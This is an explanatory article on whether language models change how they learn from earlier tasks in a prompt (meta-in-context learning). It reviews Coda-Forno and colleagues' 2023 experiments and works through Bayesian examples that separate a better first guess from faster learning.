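# Whether language models can change how they learn from the prompt

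## What it means to change how one learns, not only what one predicts

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a process in which an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. After training, the weights stay fixed, even when the model reads a prompt, the text a user gives it before it answers. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), which proposes a boundary between models and systems, accordingly counts the weights as part of the model and a prompt as an input to it.

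In-context learning is improvement at a task from examples or feedback in the prompt, while the model's weights stay unchanged. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*. A prompt pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends with "goodbye". It never mentions French or translation, but the two pairs make it fairly clear what should come next. The term "in-context learning" became common after Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They typically put ten to a hundred solved examples into the prompt, about as many as fit in the model's window of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with an instruction alone, 84.0 with one example and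 85.0 with several.

Brown and colleagues used the word "learning" without settling whether the model picks up a new task from scratch or recognises one from training. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, lean towards recognition. They argue that the model infers a hidden concept shared by the examples in the prompt and bases its predictions on it.

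Brown and colleagues also described two nested loops, and *When Context Sticks* (2026) uses the same picture. The outer loop is training, which changes the weights over a huge range of texts. The inner loop is what happens within a single prompt. If a prompt contains several tasks in a row, there is room for one more loop in between, and Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, gave a name to what they saw there. Meta-in-context learning is improvement in learning a new task that comes from earlier tasks in the same prompt. (A task here is one learning problem, such as one function to work out or one pair of slot machines to choose between; a trial is one step within it.)

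"Improvement in learning" is ambiguous. Someone who has bought eggs from twenty farms can guess the average egg weight at the twenty-first before seeing an egg from it. She also has some idea of how much farms differ, and so of how far one unusually heavy egg should move her guess. Both kinds of knowledge come from the earlier farms and improve her guesses, but only the second concerns how she learns from the new farm's eggs.

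### Learning procedures and their parts

*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) defines a supervised learning algorithm as a mapping from a set of examples and a new input to a prediction for that input. Each example pairs an input with its correct output. In the wider sense, a learning procedure is the rule that turns the data seen so far on a task into predictions or choices on that task.

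A single prediction reveals little about the procedure behind it, because two learners can agree after the data they have seen even if they would have disagreed after other data. To find out whether a procedure has changed, an experimenter has to vary the data and watch how the predictions respond. An experimenter can't just read a language model's procedure instead, because no one writes it down and it is whatever the trained network computes from the prompt.

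Four parts of a learning procedure could in principle shift with experience.

The prior is what the learner expects of a task before seeing any data from it. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained two small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) on sequences of coin tosses. For one network, the chance of a one was always either 0.2 or 0.8. For the other, it could be anything from 0 to 1. They then tested both on the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. The first network, which had the narrower prior, had a total prediction loss 2.293 bits lower over 256 predictions. The difference between exact calculations using the same two priors was 2.290 bits.

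The learning rate is the fraction of a prediction error by which an estimate moves after one observation. If the learner expected 60, saw 70 and now expects 62, its learning rate on that trial was 0.2. (Engineers use the same phrase for a setting in the training of networks, which is a different matter.)

The exploration strategy matters only when the learner chooses its own data. With two slot machines, a greedy player always pulls the one with the better average so far. Another player might give a bonus to the machine she has tried less often, because she knows less about it. The two players may hold the same beliefs about the machines and still play differently, which will soon give them different data.

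The last kind of change is in the choice of algorithm. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. A memorising predictor averages over only the urns in its training data, giving more weight to those that fit the draws so far. A generalising predictor uses the counts of each colour drawn, with a small allowance for colours not yet seen. Suppose the training urns held either 30% or 60% red balls, and the first ten draws from a new urn are all red. The memorising predictor gives just under a 60% chance of another red, because no training urn was more than 60% red. The generalising predictor, with one imaginary ball of each of two colours added to its counts, gives a chance of 11/12, or about 92%.

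These four parts overlap. Both urn predictors follow Bayes' rule, the standard way to update beliefs from data, and differ only in their priors, since one allows only a short list of urns and the other allows every possible urn. So an apparent change of algorithm may be, mathematically, a change of prior. It seems best to treat the four parts as descriptions of behaviour and to leave open whether each corresponds to anything inside a model.

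### One rule for the whole prompt

Hierarchical Bayesian inference gives the cleanest account of how earlier tasks might bear on a new one. It means inferring both the unknowns of the present task and the distribution from which tasks come. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) describes a prompt's data as generated in three steps. The first step draws λ, which all the tasks in the prompt share. The second draws each task's unknowns separately, given λ, and the third draws each task's data, given its unknowns. In the egg example, λ is the typical farm's average together with the spread between farms, a task's unknown is one farm's average, and the data are single eggs.

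Write C for the data of the present task, D for the data of all the earlier ones, Z for the present task's unknowns, x for a new input and y for the output to predict. The best prediction is then

p(y | x, C, D) = ∫∫ p(y | x, Z) · p(Z | C, λ) · p(λ | C, D) dZ dλ

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor, p(λ | C, D), is what the learner believes about the shared features after seeing all the data in the prompt, from both the earlier tasks and the present one. The middle factor, p(Z | C, λ), is what it would believe about the present task if it knew those features. The first factor, p(y | x, Z), is the prediction it would make if it also knew the task's unknowns. The integrals average this prediction over the possible values of Z and λ, weighted by how plausible they are.

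Zhu and colleagues give a longer version of the rule, which starts from a fixed distribution over λ and multiplies it by the probability of each task's data given λ. By Bayes' rule, this product is proportional to p(λ | C, D). The remaining factor is the prediction for the present task, so the two versions agree.

D appears only in the belief about λ, so the earlier tasks are evidence about what sort of task to expect and provide no further information about this particular task. Eggs from other farms, for example, are evidence about farms in general. A learner that pooled them with the present farm's eggs would be making a mistake, and an observer can easily confuse that mistake with a real change in how the learner learns.

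### A worked example

Suppose single eggs from a farm scatter around that farm's average with a variance of 25, which is a standard deviation of 5 grams. The learner wants to estimate the average. It starts from a guess of 60 grams and a prior variance, which measures how far it thinks this farm's average might lie from the guess. When every distribution is a bell curve, Bayes' rule gives the learning rate on the first egg as

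prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

With a prior variance of 100, the rate is 100/125 = 0.8. If the first egg weighs 70 grams, the estimate moves from 60 to 68. If the learner has already seen many farms whose averages are close together, its prior variance is smaller, say 6.25. The rate is then 6.25/31.25 = 0.2, and the same egg moves the estimate only to 62.

Changing the prior mean changes only where the learner starts, and how fast it learns still depends on the prior variance. If the earlier farms had kept smaller hens, the learner might start at 50 grams with its prior variance still at 100. The same egg would then move its estimate to 66 grams. The starting point and the answer are both different, but the learner has still covered 0.8 of the distance to the weight it observed.

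The gap between the two rates closes as eggs accumulate:

| Egg | Learning rate, prior variance 100 | Learning rate, prior variance 6.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

By the tenth egg there is little left to detect, so an experiment that looks only at late trials could miss a large change.

Here the experienced learner is right to learn more slowly than the inexperienced one. If farm averages vary around 60 with a variance of 6.25, then guessing 60 has an expected squared error of 6.25 before any egg arrives. After one egg, a rate of 0.2 lowers that error to 5, while a rate of 0.8 raises it to 16.25 because the learner adjusts too much to a single egg. Had the earlier farms differed more than the learner expected, its rate should have risen instead. "Learning to learn" does not have to mean learning faster,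 and a test that counts only speed-ups as success will misjudge cases like this one.

The same numbers show how the confusion over baskets arises. Suppose a learner with a prior variance of 100 mistakes four eggs from an earlier farm for eggs from the present one. Its learning rate on the next egg is 0.19, almost the same as the 0.2 of the learner that reasoned properly about farms. A low learning rate after earlier tasks is therefore weak evidence of hierarchical inference. Earlier farms that differ widely would distinguish the two learners, because the one that reasons about farms keeps its rate high while the other's still falls.

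### When a fixed rule looks like a changed one

In the egg example, the formula for the learning rate stayed the same, and so did the larger formula from which it follows. Only a number that goes into the learning-rate formula changed, and the learner had worked that number out from the earlier tasks.

More generally, the whole rule can be treated as a function of the earlier tasks D, the present data C and the new input x. With D fixed, it becomes a function of C and x, which is a learning procedure for the present task. A different D gives a different procedure. Someone who looks at one task at a time is therefore right to say that the learner has changed how it learns, even though a single, unchanging rule covers the whole prompt.

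Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sequences drawn from an alphabet of 64 symbols. Each symbol's successor depends on the symbol itself, so every symbol has its own row of probabilities to learn. In one version, a single hidden preference for certain symbols shaped all the rows. After 64 tokens, they tested predictions of what would follow symbols that had just appeared for the first time, when the sequence held no direct evidence about those symbols' rows. In one setting, the transformer's prediction beat an even guess over the 64 symbols by 0.793 bits. In a control version without the hidden preference, the gain was below 0.0005 bits. Data from some rows changed the transformer's predictions for others, even though its weights were fixed during the test and the ideal predictor it approximates is one formula applied to the entire sequence, with no separate step for estimating the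 common preference.

A language model's weights are fixed while it is in use, so the same full prompt always gives the same output probabilities. The claim that a model changes how it learns can therefore only be about what happens within a task. Such claims vary in strength.

The weakest claim is that behaviour on a new task depends on the earlier tasks. To support it, an experimenter only has to show that performance differs with and without them. Many mundane causes could produce that difference. The earlier tasks may have shown the answer format, narrowed the range of plausible numbers or supplied an answer that also happens to fit the new task.

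A stronger claim is that the model's within-task learning procedure has changed. Taken literally, this is true even if only the model's first guess has improved, since the prior is part of the procedure. In the more interesting version, the model responds differently to the same new data even after accounting for where it started, just as the learner with a rate of 0.2 responds differently from the one with 0.8. Lampinen and colleagues, describing the 2023 experiments, write that models "adapt at both levels", within tasks and across them. This describes behaviour, and how much of the stronger claim it supports depends on whether the models learn faster in later tasks or only make better first guesses.

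The hierarchical formula does not establish the strongest claim, that the model holds separate, reusable levels of learning strategy. The formula has two levels, but a network could produce the same predictions without representing λ. Even a network that did estimate λ would have a belief about tasks, which is less than a stock of strategies. The word "hierarchical" does not settle the question either, because researchers use it for different structures. In the framework of Wurgaft and colleagues, the upper level weighs the memorising predictor against the generalising one, and training sets the model's preference between them, not earlier tasks in the prompt.

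A model would show evidence of separate levels if it learned a way of exploring on slot machines and then used it on a problem where nothing it had learned about payouts was useful. It would also be evidence if researchers could alter something inside the network to change the model's learning rate without changing its first guess. Better scores on later tasks are not enough to show separate levels, because a single undivided rule could also produce them.

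## How earlier tasks in a prompt shift a model's expectations

Coda-Forno and colleagues ran most of their 2023 experiments on text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old and that they call GPT-3. For most tests they set its temperature to zero. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and at zero the model always gives its most probable continuation.

### Five machines with falling lines

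In the simplest experiment, GPT-3 had to work out functions from pairs of numbers. The prompt first described five machines, each of which used its own function to turn an input x into an output y. It then listed each machine's pairs in turn, in the form "x = 52, y = −209". The last line gave an x and ended where the y should be.

Each machine was one task and had five pairs. GPT-3 first predicted an output for Machine 1 without having seen any pairs. The experimenters then added the true pair to the prompt and asked for the next output, continuing until the last pair of Machine 5. They repeated the procedure 100 times with new machines.

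All the machines followed straight lines, y = ax + b, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The inputs ranged from 0 to 100. In preliminary runs, GPT-3 was strongly biased toward functions that rise and give positive values, so Coda-Forno and colleagues chose lines that fall and give negative values. They drew the slopes from a bell curve around −2 and the intercepts (the output when x is 0) from a bell curve around −100, both with a standard deviation of 1.

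One of the example prompts in the paper shows how much the earlier tasks could help with a later one. Machine 5 turned 52 into −209 and 18 into −138, and GPT-3 had to predict the output for 60. Someone who hadn't seen the earlier machines would need both pairs to fit a line, which gives −226 for 60. Someone who had seen them would expect a slope near −2 and an intercept near −100, so she could guess −204 for the input 52 before seeing any output from Machine 5. Once she saw the −209, she could keep the intercept at −100 and estimate the slope from that single pair as (−209 + 100)/52, or about −2.1. That gives −138 for an input of 18, which is correct.

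So seeing the earlier machines could improve both a model's first guess and how well it uses the first pair. A lower average error on later machines does not show which of these improved in GPT-3.

On the first machine alone, GPT-3's predictions improved as pairs accumulated. They matched or slightly beat those of Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method that assumes a straight line and uses Bayes' rule to update its estimates of the slope and intercept. Coda-Forno and colleagues found the match noteworthy because nobody had told GPT-3 that the functions were lines. But the regression was also at a disadvantage. Its default prior put both the slope and the intercept within a unit or so of zero, while the true intercepts, on the scale of the raw numbers, were about a hundred standard deviations away from that.

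GPT-3 did better on the fifth machine than on the first. To separate improvement within a task from improvement across tasks, Coda-Forno and colleagues fitted a simple model that predicts the error from the trial number and the task number. Each further trial lowered the error by 30.6 and each further task lowered it by 13.3, both give or take 3.1. By this measure, an extra machine with five solved pairs helped less than half as much as one more pair from the current machine. The fitted model assumes that an extra task helps equally at every trial, so it can't show where within a task the gain occurred.

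The unit of these numbers is doubtful. The paper labels them as mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between prediction and truth, but they look far too small. Because slopes varied from machine to machine, even a learner that knew the true distribution of machines would have an average squared error of about 3,300 on its first prediction for a new one. That error alone would add about 670 to an average over five trials, yet the axis on the paper's chart of GPT-3's error by task is marked from 40 to 80. The same learner's average absolute error on the first prediction would be about 40, so the chart may show absolute errors, or square roots of squared ones. The error fell with both trials and tasks whatever the unit, but comparing the coefficients with those from other studies would be unwise.

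### Asking for a function before there is any data

Coda-Forno and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 improved because its prior moved toward the true distribution of machines. To check, they needed to see what GPT-3 expected of a machine before the prompt included any of that machine's pairs.

Before each task, they asked GPT-3 for an output at the first of 20 evenly spaced inputs, added its answer to the prompt as though it were a real observation, and repeated this for each remaining input in order. They set the temperature to one so that GPT-3 sampled answers according to its own probabilities instead of always giving the most likely one. They discarded predictions with an absolute value of 10,000 or more.

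The 20 answers trace out one function. If the model's predictions fit together as Bayes' rule requires, that function is a random draw from its prior. The reason is that the probability of a whole set of outputs is a product of one-step predictions:

p(y₁, y₂, …, y₂₀) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · … · p(y₂₀ | y₁, …, y₁₉)

Each factor on the right is the model's prediction for one output given the outputs already in the prompt, and the procedure samples each output from that prediction. Repeating the procedure shows what kinds of functions the model expects.

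Before the first machine, these functions mostly rose and had positive values. After two machines they fell and had negative values, much like the real ones. The intercepts were centred around zero at first and took slightly longer to change, shifting toward −100 after three machines.

This seems good evidence that earlier tasks changed what GPT-3 expected, and the change was large. It is less clear how this happened, because a model that pooled the pairs from all the earlier machines would also produce falling functions with negative values. The claim that the new prior *drives* the improvement is an inference from a correlation, since no experiment changed GPT-3's expectations while holding the rest of the prompt fixed. The inference is still plausible, because a learner that expects falling lines will make better first guesses about them.

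The method also depends on the model's predictions being coherent. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Fabian Falck and colleagues that language models violate some of the properties Bayesian predictions must have. If so, the model's own earlier answers may partly shape the sampled functions, and the model may have no single prior to recover. A shift from rising to falling functions is probably too large for this to explain, but finer details of the elicited priors are less reliable.

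Iterated learning, a technique from psychology, could provide a second measure of a model's prior. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applies it to GPT-4. In the coin version, the experimenter picks a chance of heads, simulates ten flips and asks the model to estimate the chance from the result. That estimate becomes the true chance for the next ten flips, and so on. If each estimate is a random draw from the model's beliefs after seeing the flips, the estimates eventually settle into the model's prior, whatever the starting chance. But *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes models whose estimates are random draws from models that decide deterministically, and a deterministic model's chain of estimates need not reveal a prior.

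GPT-3's initial bias toward rising functions may come from the relationships that people tend to write about. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning and decision making*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent about 10,000 problems in which one everyday quantity predicts another, such as predicting weight from calories eaten. About 75% of the resulting functions were linear, and the lines fitted to them tended strongly to have positive slopes and intercepts near zero. People show the same bias in function-learning experiments. The study used a different model and a different request, so it is only indirect evidence about GPT-3. But if rising lines through the origin are common in ordinary data, GPT-3 began with a reasonable prior that was wrong for these machines.

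Coda-Forno and colleagues picked the falling lines because GPT-3 did not expect them, which left a lot of room for earlier tasks to help. If a model's expectations were already about right, earlier tasks could help much less, and a small effect would not mean that they had no influence on the model.

They also ran the experiment with quadratic functions, whose graphs are curves. They report that GPT-3 again improved both within and across tasks, so the effect does not depend on the functions being straight lines. Here too, every machine in a prompt used a function from the same family, so GPT-3 only had to learn about one family at a time.

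### Forty-two real datasets

Real prediction problems have less in common than five machines drawn from one bell curve, so Coda-Forno and colleagues also used a benchmark of 60 real-world datasets, each with several features that predict a numerical target. They used five features per task and dropped the datasets with fewer, which left 42. From datasets with more, they kept the five features that were individually most closely related to the target. They rescaled all features and targets to run from −1 to 1.

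Each prompt contained five data points from each of five randomly chosen datasets. The points appeared as lists of numbers under headings such as "Task 5", with no names for the datasets or the features. GPT-3 therefore couldn't use what it might know about, say, house prices, and had to rely on the numbers.

GPT-3's predictions improved with more points from the same dataset, and they were better on the fifth dataset than on the first. By then it matched Bayesian linear regression and did only slightly worse than a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Coda-Forno and colleagues describe this performance as competitive with traditional algorithms. It is, but only in a comparison where every method has very little data. Even on the last trial, there are only four solved points from the current dataset, while a linear formula with five features has six unknowns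 (one coefficient per feature and an intercept). Four points can't determine six unknowns, so each method has to rely on its prior assumptions.

Most of GPT-3's gain came on the first trial, before it had seen any target values from the new dataset. Coda-Forno and colleagues thought GPT-3 might have learned the usual range of targets from the earlier tasks. To test this, they counted how often its predictions were at or beyond the limits of −1 and 1. Such extreme predictions were much rarer after the earlier tasks.

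GPT-3 thus learned something true and useful, but the experimenters had created much of it by rescaling the targets. The original datasets would have had targets on all sorts of scales, and rescaling gave them all the same range. A model that learned only that the next answer should be between −1 and 1 from four unrelated datasets could still make far better first guesses. The result is therefore good evidence that expectations carry over between datasets with different contents, but weaker evidence that GPT-3 learned anything about how real features relate to real targets. In the paper's separate analysis of task similarity, GPT-3's errors were smaller when the new data resembled the old, which suggests that the range isn't the whole explanation.

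### Exam questions from other subjects

The last experiment replaced the numerical tasks with questions from Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Coda-Forno and colleagues used only the science, technology, engineering and mathematics subjects, because questions in the others were too long for several to fit in GPT-3's prompt.

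In the ordinary condition, the prompt contained zero, one or two solved questions from the same subject as the test question. In the meta-in-context condition, the experimenters added six more solved questions at the start of the prompt, three from each of two other subjects. For example, a question on anatomy might follow three on abstract algebra and three on physics.

The benefit was largest when the prompt held no solved question from the test subject. GPT-3 answered 55.1% correctly after the six questions from other subjects, which the paper reports as a 22.4% improvement without specifying whether it means percentage points. If it does, GPT-3 had scored 32.7% without any examples, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

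Knowledge of abstract algebra is unlikely to explain the large jump in anatomy performance from near chance to over half. The six questions also indicated that the prompt was a multiple-choice test and that the right continuation was a single letter, and GPT-3 may already have learned many of the answers. Coda-Forno and colleagues mention earlier work by Sewon Min and colleagues that makes this explanation more credible. Min's group replaced the correct labels in solved examples with random ones and found that performance barely dropped, which suggests that examples often help by showing a model what kind of task it faces.

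The published supplement adds a matched control in which GPT-3 received the same number of solved questions as in the meta-in-context condition, but all from the subject of the test question. Coda-Forno and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, where the earlier tasks are as similar as possible to the new one. Matching the number of questions avoids crediting the variety of subjects for an improvement that extra examples of any kind would have produced. But the control can't show whether the earlier questions help by supplying knowledge or by showing the format, because questions from the same subject show the format just as well as questions from other subjects. Six questions in the same layout with random answers would have been more informative about this.

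### Which models showed the effect

Coda-Forno and colleagues repeated the falling-lines experiment on three smaller models from the GPT-3 family and on five open models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of them did not benefit from earlier tasks.

| Model | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Falling lines | Improved across tasks |
| text-ada, text-babbage, text-curie | Falling lines | No improvement across tasks |
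| MPT-30b | Falling lines | Improved across tasks |
| Falcon-40b | Falling lines | No improvement across tasks |
| Llama-2 models | Falling lines | No improvement across tasks |
| GPT-4 | Real datasets | Slightly worse than text-davinci-002, both before and after earlier tasks |

Within the GPT-3 family, only the largest model showed the effect, which is why Coda-Forno and colleagues call it emergent. The open models don't follow the same pattern with size. Falcon-40b showed no effect, even though it has 10 billion more weights than MPT-30b, which did show it.

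Coda-Forno and colleagues propose that the length of the context window in training might matter. MPT-30b could take in about 8,000 tokens, while the Llama-2 models had trained with a window of 4,096. They describe the idea as speculative, and there are reasons to doubt it. Twenty-five short pairs of numbers take up a few hundred tokens, so the whole prompt fits easily in every model's window. If the window matters, training on longer texts must teach a model to make better use of earlier text, even when it is only a short way back. The original GPT-3 had an even shorter window, so text-davinci-002 would be hard to reconcile with the idea unless its own training used much longer texts. The open models also differ in their training data and in many other ways, so a single success among five can't show which difference was responsible.

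GPT-4's result is also hard to interpret. OpenAI released the model while the experiments were under way, and Coda-Forno and colleagues repeated only the test on real datasets with it. Its predictions were more extreme than GPT-3's, especially on the first trial. On that trial, its output was sometimes a statement that it had no information about how the variables were related, rather than a number. The experimenters then added an instruction to sample a value from its prior and to answer only with a number. As a result, the two models did not always get the same prompt on the first trial, where the first-guess effect appears. GPT-4's slightly worse score is therefore weak evidence about whether stronger models gain less from earlier tasks.

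All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. No one appears to have published a rerun of the regression experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, although it would now be much easier to do. Coda-Forno and colleagues wrote that perhaps their most significant shortcoming was using only a handful of data points per task, which they attributed to limited context windows and cost. *EvaLearn* (2025) cites their paper but runs a different kind of experiment, testing models on sequences of whole problems.

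The closest work to a follow-up to the 2023 paper is by Akata and colleagues, whose senior author, Eric Schulz, worked on both. They tested open models from the Qwen-3, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral families on functions, with up to 49 solved examples. They drew the functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A formula called a kernel sets how smooth the functions tend to be. With enough examples, the models' errors often came close to those of a statistical method that was given the correct kernel. But each prompt contained only one function, so the models never had an earlier task to learn from.

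Their study does show that a measured prior can easily mislead. Akata and colleagues calculated how probable the models' predictions were under different kernels. On functions of one variable the roughest kernel fitted best, which suggested that the models expected jagged functions. But the same analysis also suggested a jagged prior for a Gaussian process that they had built with a smooth one. Rough kernels allow a wide range of outcomes, so they rarely make any prediction very improbable. After a correction for this, smoother kernels sometimes fitted the models' predictions better, although the predictions still indicated a prior for functions that vary over short distances.

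Akata and colleagues shifted these expectations through further training on smooth functions, which changed weights in small add-on modules. This training is part of the outer loop of learning, not the learning that happens within a prompt. The result shows that a newer model's expectations about functions can shift, but not whether four earlier functions in the prompt would be enough to shift them.

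One recent experiment put earlier tasks before a new one. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models a long walk through a hidden layout, such as a grid, whose positions were named with arbitrary words. The prompt then gave examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid, and the model had to apply it to a new word. Open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families did poorly, with accuracies of around 40% even on a four-by-four grid.

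Lepori and colleagues tested whether the models had failed only because they did not see that the examples were related to the walk. They placed worked examples of the entire problem at the start of the prompt, and the models still performed poorly. When the prompt instead listed the coordinates of every word, accuracy rose substantially, to more than 75% for some models on the small grid. In this task, the models had difficulty using a layout they had to infer, even when they knew what sort of problem to expect.

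## How to tell faster learning from a better first guess

A test for meta-in-context learning puts several tasks into one prompt and records the error at each trial of each task in a grid, with a row for each task and a column for each trial. Errors that shrink along a row show learning within a task, and errors that shrink down a column show that earlier tasks helped at that trial. In the first column the model has no data from the current task, so any improvement there must come from a better first guess. To find out whether the model also learns faster, an experimenter has to look at how the errors change from the first column to the later ones.

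If the row averages fall from task to task, earlier tasks have probably helped, but you can't tell from the averages whether the model learns any faster than before.

### Three learning curves

Suppose a learner's errors on its first task are 100, 60 and 36, so that 60% of the error remains after each trial. The table shows two possible outcomes on a later task.

| Trial | First task | Later task, better start | Later task, faster learning |
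|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 36 | 18 | 9 |
| Average | 65.3 | 32.7 | 46.3 |

With the better start, the learner begins with half the error, and 60% of the error still remains after each trial. With faster learning, it begins with the same error as before, but only 30% remains after each trial. The average error falls in both cases, and it falls further with the better start, so a lower average doesn't show that learning is faster. The error on the second trial doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because it is 30 in both.

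Feder and Urbanke similarly argue that a good average loss does not by itself show that a transformer that predicts sequences follows Bayes' rule. They cite work from 2024 that splits the error of the best possible predictor into two parts, one from having to learn what kinds of tasks there are and the other from having to learn the current task. An average over trials combines the two.

So the evidence has to come from the shape of the curve, which depends on how one plots it. In raw numbers, the learner with the better start seems to have slowed down, because its error falls by 20 and then 12, compared with 40 and then 24 on the first task. On a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios take up equal distances, its two curves are parallel and only the starting point differs. If the later errors were instead 80, 40 and 16, the raw falls would be the same as on the first task, but the proportional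 falls would be larger, so the logarithmic plot would show faster learning.

Proportional falls seem the more natural measure when errors shrink towards zero, but the logarithmic scale isn't neutral. Suppose two learners weigh eggs and follow Bayes' rule, with the same noise variance of 25 as before. The first has seen no other farms, and its first guess has an expected squared error of 100. The second has seen many, and its expected squared error is 25. If both are right about how uncertain they are, one egg reduces the first learner's error from 100 to 20 and the second's from 25 to 12.5. The experienced learner looks slower on both scales, yet the egg adds the same 0.04 to the reciprocal of each learner's error (from 0.01 to 0.05, and from 0.04 to 0.08). A slope is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of how the learner is supposed to work.

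### What the 2023 regression could detect

The model that Coda-Forno and colleagues fitted to the errors on the falling lines has this form:

error = c + a × trial + b × task

The equation gives every task the same slope across trials. A negative b means that errors are lower on later tasks, and b is negative for both of the later tasks in the table. Fitting the equation to the first task and the later task with the better start gives a = −24 and b = −32.7. Fitting it to the first task and the later task with faster learning gives a = −38.75 and b = −19. A reader can't tell from these values which learner started better and which learned faster.

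To detect a change of slope, the equation needs an interaction, which is a term that lets the effect of one more trial depend on the task:

error = c + a × trial + b × task + d × (trial × task)

If the first task counts as 0 and the later one as 1, d in raw errors is +16 for the better start and −13.5 for faster learning. With the logarithms of the errors, d is zero for the better start and −0.69 for faster learning. An experimenter should probably report both versions, because a positive d in raw errors can simply mean there was less error left to remove.

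Coda-Forno and colleagues report no such term for the function-learning errors, so their statistical test doesn't compare the shapes of the error curves. Readers can compare them by eye, because the paper plots the errors on the first and fifth machines trial by trial. The omission is a little surprising, since their analysis of how GPT-3 chose between slot machines includes interactions with task number.

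The experiment on real datasets also fails to separate faster learning from a better first guess. Coda-Forno and colleagues write that a good first guess "is not the full picture", citing the benefit of similar earlier tasks. But similar tasks could also improve the first guess. The equation behind this claim includes trial and similarity as separate effects, again with no interaction, so it can't show that similar tasks made GPT-3 learn faster.

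### Similar tasks help, but it is unclear why

In their supplement, Coda-Forno and colleagues extended the similarity analysis to the falling lines. They averaged the distance between each machine's slope and intercept and those of the earlier machines, then added the negative of that average to the equation as a measure of similarity. Similarity had a strong effect, and the effect of task number appeared to vanish. They conclude that in this experiment only similar tasks reduce the error.

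If that is right, more experience helped GPT-3 only when the earlier machines resembled the new one. Coda-Forno and colleagues take this as support for their account, since a meta-learner should benefit most from related tasks. They found the same pattern with slot machines and exam questions. For the exam questions, they used MPT-30b and Falcon-40b and measured similarity by how close the subjects' names were in meaning. Falcon-40b's accuracy rose with similarity about as much as MPT-30b's, even though Falcon-40b had shown no benefit from earlier tasks when tested on the falling lines. This suggests that a model can be sensitive to similarity without showing much meta-in-context learning, although the two tests used very different tasks.

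It is also odd that the task effect vanished when similarity was added to the equation. Each machine was drawn independently from the same distribution, so the fourth machine was on average no closer to its predecessors than the second was. Among machines that have predecessors, similarity and task number are therefore unrelated except by chance, and adding one to the equation shouldn't remove the effect of the other. The first machine has no predecessors, and Coda-Forno and colleagues do not state what similarity they gave it. If they left it out, the task effect may have vanished because most of the gain came between the first machine and the second. If they gave it a low value, "similarity" partly measured whether the model had seen any earlier machine. Their code is public, so someone could check, but until then the finding seems weak evidence that only similar machines helped.

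The measure is also crude because it treats a difference of 1 in the slope the same as a difference of 1 in the intercept. At an input of 50, the slope difference changes the output by 50, while the intercept difference changes it by 1.

The rival explanation is that GPT-3 copied earlier outputs. When a new input resembles one from an earlier task, a model can repeat the earlier output, perhaps with a small adjustment, and do well whenever the tasks are alike. Under the distribution of the falling lines, a learner that guessed 0 for every input on a new machine would have an average squared error of about 46,700. Repeating the output of the closest input among twenty earlier pairs would reduce the error to about 6,700, and a learner that knew the true distribution of machines would reach about 3,300. Copying would provide more than 90% of the possible reduction in error on the first guess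 without learning what the machines have in common.

A similarity effect doesn't distinguish faster learning from a better first guess, because both predict it. A learner that has worked out the typical slope will also make its smallest errors on machines with typical slopes, which tend to be most similar to the earlier machines.

### Evidence for copying and pooling

Work on ordinary in-context learning gives some support to the copying explanation. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) gave models very many solved examples and found that the gains did not come from processing many examples together. According to *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024), they tested this by limiting how far the model could relate the examples to one another, and the results suggest that models mostly retrieve similar examples.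 The later paper objects that the experiment covered only classification and that the comparison may have been biased, because the restricted version had access to more examples.

Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, show mathematically that a similarity effect can arise from mere pooling. They analyse a simplified one-layer transformer on prompts that contain several linear tasks. Each task has its own list of coefficients, which determine how inputs turn into outputs. The network effectively averages over all the examples so far, whichever task they came from. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and very long prompts, both in training and in use, the error on task t due to mixing the tasks is

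‖(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₜ)/t − wₜ‖²

where wₜ stands for the coefficients of the current task and the double bars for the length of the difference. If there is one earlier task, both lists of coefficients have length 1 and the angle between them is θ, this comes to (1 − cos θ)/2. The error is 0 when the tasks are identical, 0.5 when they are at right angles, and 1 when they are opposites, which is no better than always predicting zero. When prompts are shorter, earlier tasks that resemble the current one also reduce the error due to having few examples. So this network does better after similar tasks and worse after dissimilar ones, and all it does is average.

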